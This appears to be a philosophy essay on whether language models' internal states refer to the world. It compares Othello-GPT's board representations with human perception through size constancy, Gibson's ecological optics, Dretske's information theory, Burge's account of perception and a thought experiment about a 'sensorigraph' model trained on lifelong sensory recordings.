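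synthsentience's blog post *LLMs Don't Just Process Language* argues that what people call direct experience is already a representation built from sensory data. It compares tokens to nerve impulses rather than particles of light, because tokens and nerve impulses have both been through some processing before they arrive. However, text has been through much more. Someone who writes "a man is standing twenty metres away" has already recognised a man and worked out the distance. A language model starts from other perceivers' conclusions, so it has less to work out, but it also has less evidence to check those conclusions against.

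In the comments on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how the electrical potentials and chemicals inside our own skulls acquire meaning. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, Barenholtz is willing to give up the third step of the parity argument and hold that human language and imagery also generate their own continuations without being grounded in the world. This view is consistent, but it means the objection no longer identifies anything that people have and a network lacks.

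### One angle and three heights

The sceptic's reply about light draws on the work of many vision scientists, who describe seeing as inverse optics. The laws of optics determine what image a scene will cast on the retina, and the visual system has to work backwards from the image to the scene. This is difficult because many scenes cast the same image.

An object of height *s*, centred at eye level at a distance *d*, takes up a visual angle of

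θ = 2 arctan(*s* ÷ 2*d*).

| Object | Height | Distance | Visual angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doll | 0.09 m | 1 m | 5.2° |
| Small child | 0.9 m | 10 m | 5.2° |
| Adult | 1.8 m | 20 m | 5.2° |

A viewer can't tell from the angle alone which of the three is there. If the visual system also has an estimate of distance, it can recover the height, which at this angle is 0.09 times the distance. One clue to distance is how far the eyes turn inwards, since they turn more for nearer things. For pupils 6.3 cm apart, the two lines of sight meet at 3.6° for the doll, 0.36° for the child and 0.18° for the adult. This clue easily separates the doll from the others, but helps much less in telling the child from the adult.

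When the adult walks from 20 metres to 10, the angle doubles to 10.3°, yet the person doesn't seem to double in height. Psychologists call this size constancy. In 1941 Alfred Holway and Edwin Boring tested it with discs placed at distances from about 3 to 37 metres. Each disc took up one degree of the observer's view, so the nearest was about 5 cm across and the farthest about 64 cm. Observers adjusted a nearby disc until it looked the same size as the test disc. With a normal view, their settings followed the true sizes closely. When they looked with one eye through a small hole, and the experimenters hid most of the surroundings, the settings shifted towards a single size, which is what people would choose if they could see only the angle.

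The estimate can also go wrong. An Ames room looks rectangular through its peephole, but one back corner is about twice as far from the viewer as the other. A person standing in the more distant corner looks about half their real height because the viewer's visual system combines the correct angle with the wrong distance.

### Gibson's answer

James Gibson thought inverse optics began from the wrong input, a single frozen image. Animals move about in light that surfaces have structured, and Gibson argued that this ambient light contains patterns that specify the layout of their surroundings.

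One such pattern involves the horizon. For a viewer on flat ground whose eyes are 1.6 metres up, the horizon appears level with points 1.6 metres above the ground, whatever their distance. It crosses the adult eight-ninths of the way from feet to crown, so the adult is 1.6 ÷ (8/9) = 1.8 metres tall. The top of the child's head is nine-sixteenths of the way from the child's feet to the horizon, so the child is 1.6 × 9/16 = 0.9 metres tall. The viewer can get both heights from proportions in the light without knowing either distance.

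The calculation requires flat ground and feet that touch it. A theorist of inverse optics would say the visual system assumes these things, and Gibson would say they are facts about the places where animals live. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1981 that even if the light specifies the layout, Gibson still has to explain how an animal gets from the light to the layout, which they thought takes inference. *Vision and Mind* (Noe and Thompson, 2002) reprints their paper along with work by David Marr and Richard Gregory, who both treat seeing as working out what caused the image.

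If Gibson is right, light and the regularities of the environment determine the scene, just as the moves and rules of Othello determine the board. Premise 1 of the objection would then be true of vision as well, and the parity argument would have no gap. It would be strange to conclude from this that we see only light and not people.

### Why the percept is not about the image

The parity argument implies that the objection is mistaken but doesn't identify the mistake. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) suggests what it might be. On Dretske's account, a signal carries the information that something is the case if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is the case is 1. A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is pressing the button, but it also carries information about the current in the wires. Perception involves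 intermediate steps too, so Dretske needs to explain why a percept represents the object perceived rather than one of the steps between the object and the percept.

Constancy gives him that reason. The adult looks about 1.8 metres tall both at 20 metres, where the angle is 5.2°, and at 10 metres, where it is 10.3°. Because the perceived height is the same both times, nobody could work out the angle from it. The perceived height therefore carries information about the person's actual height but not about the particular image that conveyed it.

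Dretske needed a further step to get from information to content, because a belief can be false and information in this sense can't. A photograph of the man carries the information that he is tall, but also information about the colour of his coat and the weather. The belief that he is tall leaves out the rest. Dretske argued that content depends on leaving information out in this way, and that during learning a state comes to stand for one condition. Something else can later trigger the state, and its content is then false.

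In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge uses constancy to distinguish perceiving from merely registering a stimulus. A single-celled organism that swims away from light only registers how much light reaches it. An animal perceives when its visual system can separate the effects of the object from those of angle, distance or lighting, and so track the same size or shape as the stimulation changes. For Burge, these constancies mark where a state begins to represent something beyond the animal's sensory surface.

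Othello-GPT is a close comparison. D3, C3, C4 and C4, C3, D3 are different inputs that lead to the same board. If the part of the activations that encodes the board is the same after both, nobody could recover the move order from that part. The complete activations do preserve the order, just as the visual system as a whole retains the angle. A network can also lack constancy. In tests by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, the Othello network trained on championship games predicted legal moves very well but did not treat different move sequences that led to the same board alike.

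A sceptic can answer that the constant state represents the class of all transcripts that lead to this board. But one could equally say that the percept of a 1.8-metre person represents a class of retinal images. A sceptic who accepts the first description and rejects the second needs to identify a relevant difference between seeing and predicting text.

### Contact with the thing represented

Causal contact is the obvious candidate for a difference between human perception and a language model's processing of text. When the adult steps forward, the light changes at once and the percept follows. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, say that people have this direct contact with the world and models lack it, so any grounding in a model's output comes from the people who wrote its training text. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024),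 David Chalmers considers the related argument that language models don't think because thought requires sensory capacities and they have none. He rejects it, and notes that its defenders could still exempt models that process images and sound and control a body.

The lack of contact has measurable effects. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained without sensory input matched people on features unrelated to the senses or movement but fell short on sensory and motor features. Similarly, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), text preserves how concepts relate to one another, but a system loses whatever it would have to look up in its own perception. Some sensory structure does survive in text. Wang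 and colleagues (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, found that sensory prompts bring a text-trained model's representations closer to those of networks trained on images or sound.

Losing detail is different from losing reference, though. *Language captures rich information about perceptibility* reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4, sighted adults and adults blind from birth judged whether someone could see or hear something described in a short scenario. The scenarios varied the object's size, its distance (from right beside the observer to a block away) and whether the observer glanced or stared. A blind participant who judges that someone could see a bus from a block away, but not a coin, is making a judgement about sight, even though they learned about sight largely from what other people say.

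Lyre (2024) treats causal grounding as a matter of degree, which seems a sensible way to treat directness, and finds basic evidence of causal, functional and social grounding in language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière also concede that models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend completely on human intermediaries. But a sceptic who relies on this difference is objecting to how the input was produced, and the original objection was supposed to apply whatever the input's source. Othello-GPT would also do rather well on directness, since the causal chain from the simulator's stored position to the model's training games is much shorter than the chain from the harbour at Marseille to a sentence on Wikipedia.

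### Scenes that the input leaves open

The sceptic could instead appeal to inverse optics and argue that a percept is about the world because it goes beyond the input, selecting one scene from the many that fit, while an Othello board adds nothing to the moves. If Gibson is wrong, this distinguishes ordinary seeing from the Othello case. It doesn't distinguish seeing from every text-trained model, because some models represent a chess player's skill or a city's position, which also go beyond the tokens in the prompt.

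Even for Othello, the proposal implies that a network's state can stop being about the board when the network receives more of the game. When the lorry drowned out White's reply to D3, a listener could only estimate the colour of the disc on D4. A network that encoded this estimate would go beyond its input, so by the sceptic's standard its state could be about the board. Once the missing reply arrived, the moves would determine the colour of every disc, and the state would be about the moves again. This is odd, because hearing more of a game can hardly make someone's thoughts less about it.

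Underdetermination explains why perception needs assumptions about the world and why those assumptions can produce illusions like the Ames room, but it is a poor test of whether a percept is about the world. The best estimate of a hidden state is still a function of the input, so a percept that goes beyond the image also satisfies the first step of the parity argument.

### Acting and finding out

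A viewer who can't tell the child from the adult can walk towards them. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Stevan Harnad argues that a system needs this kind of ability to ground words. It must be able to interact, as a robot can, with the things the words are about. He says that language models pass verbal tests by "cheating" with a superhuman store of text from people who have that capacity. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) compares a model to a person who can't see, hear or speak, whose brain is fed words directly and who is driven to produce likely ones. It argues that a machine's symbols have meaning only in light of its own goals and experience.

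Action matters for development. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark except for daily sessions in a striped drum. In each pair, one kitten walked around the drum in a harness that moved a small gondola carrying the other, so both saw much the same thing. Afterwards the walkers put out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface, and avoided an apparent drop. The passengers did neither reliably until they had spent time moving about freely. Similar visual input produced different abilities, depending on whether a kitten's own movements caused the changes in what it saw. But the result concerns the visual guidance of movement, and doesn't show that the passengers' visual states were about nothing.

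During training, Othello-GPT's predictions never affected the next move in the transcript. Suppose engineers now connected it to a game server, let it play, and adjusted its weights whenever the server rejected a move. It would then act and receive correction, but its board state might remain exactly the same function of the moves. If a sceptic grants that the state has become meaningful, then being a function of the moves never prevented it from having meaning. A sceptic who still disagrees must accept that adding action was not enough to make the state meaningful.

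Coelho Mollo and Millière compare two actual systems and reach different conclusions about them. In SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the robot's success or failure never changes the language model, so they think the robot's body contributes nothing to what the model's states refer to. In a system by Hill and colleagues, an agent in a virtual room looks at an unfamiliar object, receives the text "This is a dax", and later earns a reward for picking up the dax when told to. They have little doubt that this agent's states refer to things in its virtual room. More recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are closer to this agent than to SayCan because they train on images, language and movements together.

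Cojocariu asks for more than this kind of training could provide. On this account, organisms achieve grounding through encounters with a world that matters to them, and very simple minds do so without representing anything. That would exclude Othello-GPT regardless of what anyone found in its activations. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) takes the opposite view, using the example of a brain in a vat that has read everything ever written about painting and about bears. The brain would need to acquire motor skills before it could paint, but it would already have the structural knowledge.

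### A lifetime of recordings

Coelho Mollo and Millière devised a thought experiment that separates having senses from having reference. In it, millions of people have a brain implant from birth, the sensorigraph, that perfectly records everything their senses take in and every movement they make. Engineers cut the recordings into clips, say five seconds long, and train a network called the S-model to predict each clip from the ones before it. Given the start of someone's recording, the S-model can continue it with sights, sounds and movements indistinguishable from a real person's.

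To do this well, the S-model would need something like size constancy. Suppose a clip shows a figure that takes up 5.2° and is walking towards the viewer at 1.4 metres per second. An adult who started 20 metres away will be 13 metres away after five seconds and take up 7.9°. A child who started 10 metres away will be 3 metres away and take up about 17°. The S-model can't predict the next view from the angle alone, so training would favour states that separate height from distance.

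Its words would also have the richest possible links to sights, sounds and movements. Yet like a language model, it learns by predicting the next item in a record that people produced, and it never touches anything itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that even such rich links don't secure reference by themselves. They accept that the recordings carry far more information about the world than text does, but consider this a difference of degree. Among real systems, they consider CLIP, a network that learns to match photographs with their captions, a worse candidate for reference than a text-only chatbot that developers have trained to be truthful.

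Their argument doesn't show that the S-model's states don't refer to anything. If predicting the next clip selects for states that track height, then their own tentative argument about board games implies that those states might be about height. The states would then refer to height because they were selected for tracking it, and the senses would only have supplied the information.

The parity argument also applies most directly to the S-model, because a recording made this morning could give it the same stimulation that reached a person's brain. If the person saw a friend on the quay and the S-model represented nothing, the explanation can't be that the S-model's state was a function of its input, since the friend's appearance reached both of them through the same input. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the right patterns of co-occurrence are enough for grounding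 if they are "caused in the right way". That condition would have to explain any difference in grounding between the person and the S-model.

### What the visual system is for

Biological function is the remaining candidate. Natural selection would have favoured animals that responded to a predator's size and not merely to its visual angle. On theories that tie content to selection, visual states therefore have the function of tracking size, so they are in error when a person in an Ames room looks half their height.

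It is hard to see why the severity of an error's consequences should decide what a state is about, even though a wrong percept can kill an animal and a wrong prediction only slightly increases a network's training penalty. Training also differs from evolution, but people learn to recognise lighthouses and X-rays within a lifetime, and natural selection didn't shape them to recognise either. For a strong claim of grounding, Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, require that the relevant mechanisms be inside the agent and that the agent acquired them through either learning or evolution. The harder issue is whether predicting tokens gives a state a function that concerns anything except tokens.

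Burge doubts that biological function can explain content at all. Natural selection favours survival, and it favours accuracy only where accuracy helps survival. A mouse that takes every moving shadow for a hawk may do very well, because a false alarm is much less harmful than a missed hawk. Its states can serve their biological purpose while misrepresenting the world. If Burge is right, a network's lack of an evolutionary history is a less direct reason to deny that its states have content, and the sceptic has to ask instead about constancy and about the causes that shaped those states.

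Coelho Mollo and Millière consider an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained one. It would compute the same activations from every prompt, but they hold that its states would have no content, because nothing had selected them for anything. On their view, then, two networks can compute the same function of the same input even though only one has states with content. This helps someone who thinks text-trained networks have the wrong history, but it doesn't help the original objection, which relied on the function alone.

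The comparison with perception doesn't establish that Othello-GPT's board means anything either. In another comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wolfgang Stegemann points out that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Its reading is a function of the surrounding heat and how it was built. A sunburn is a function of sunlight and skin, but it isn't about the sun. Percepts, thermometer readings and sunburns all depend on an input and on whatever receives it, so this dependence isn't evidence for or against meaning in a network. Anyone who credits the recovered board with meaning has to argue from another similarity to perception, such as its constancy across different transcripts or the history that selected it.
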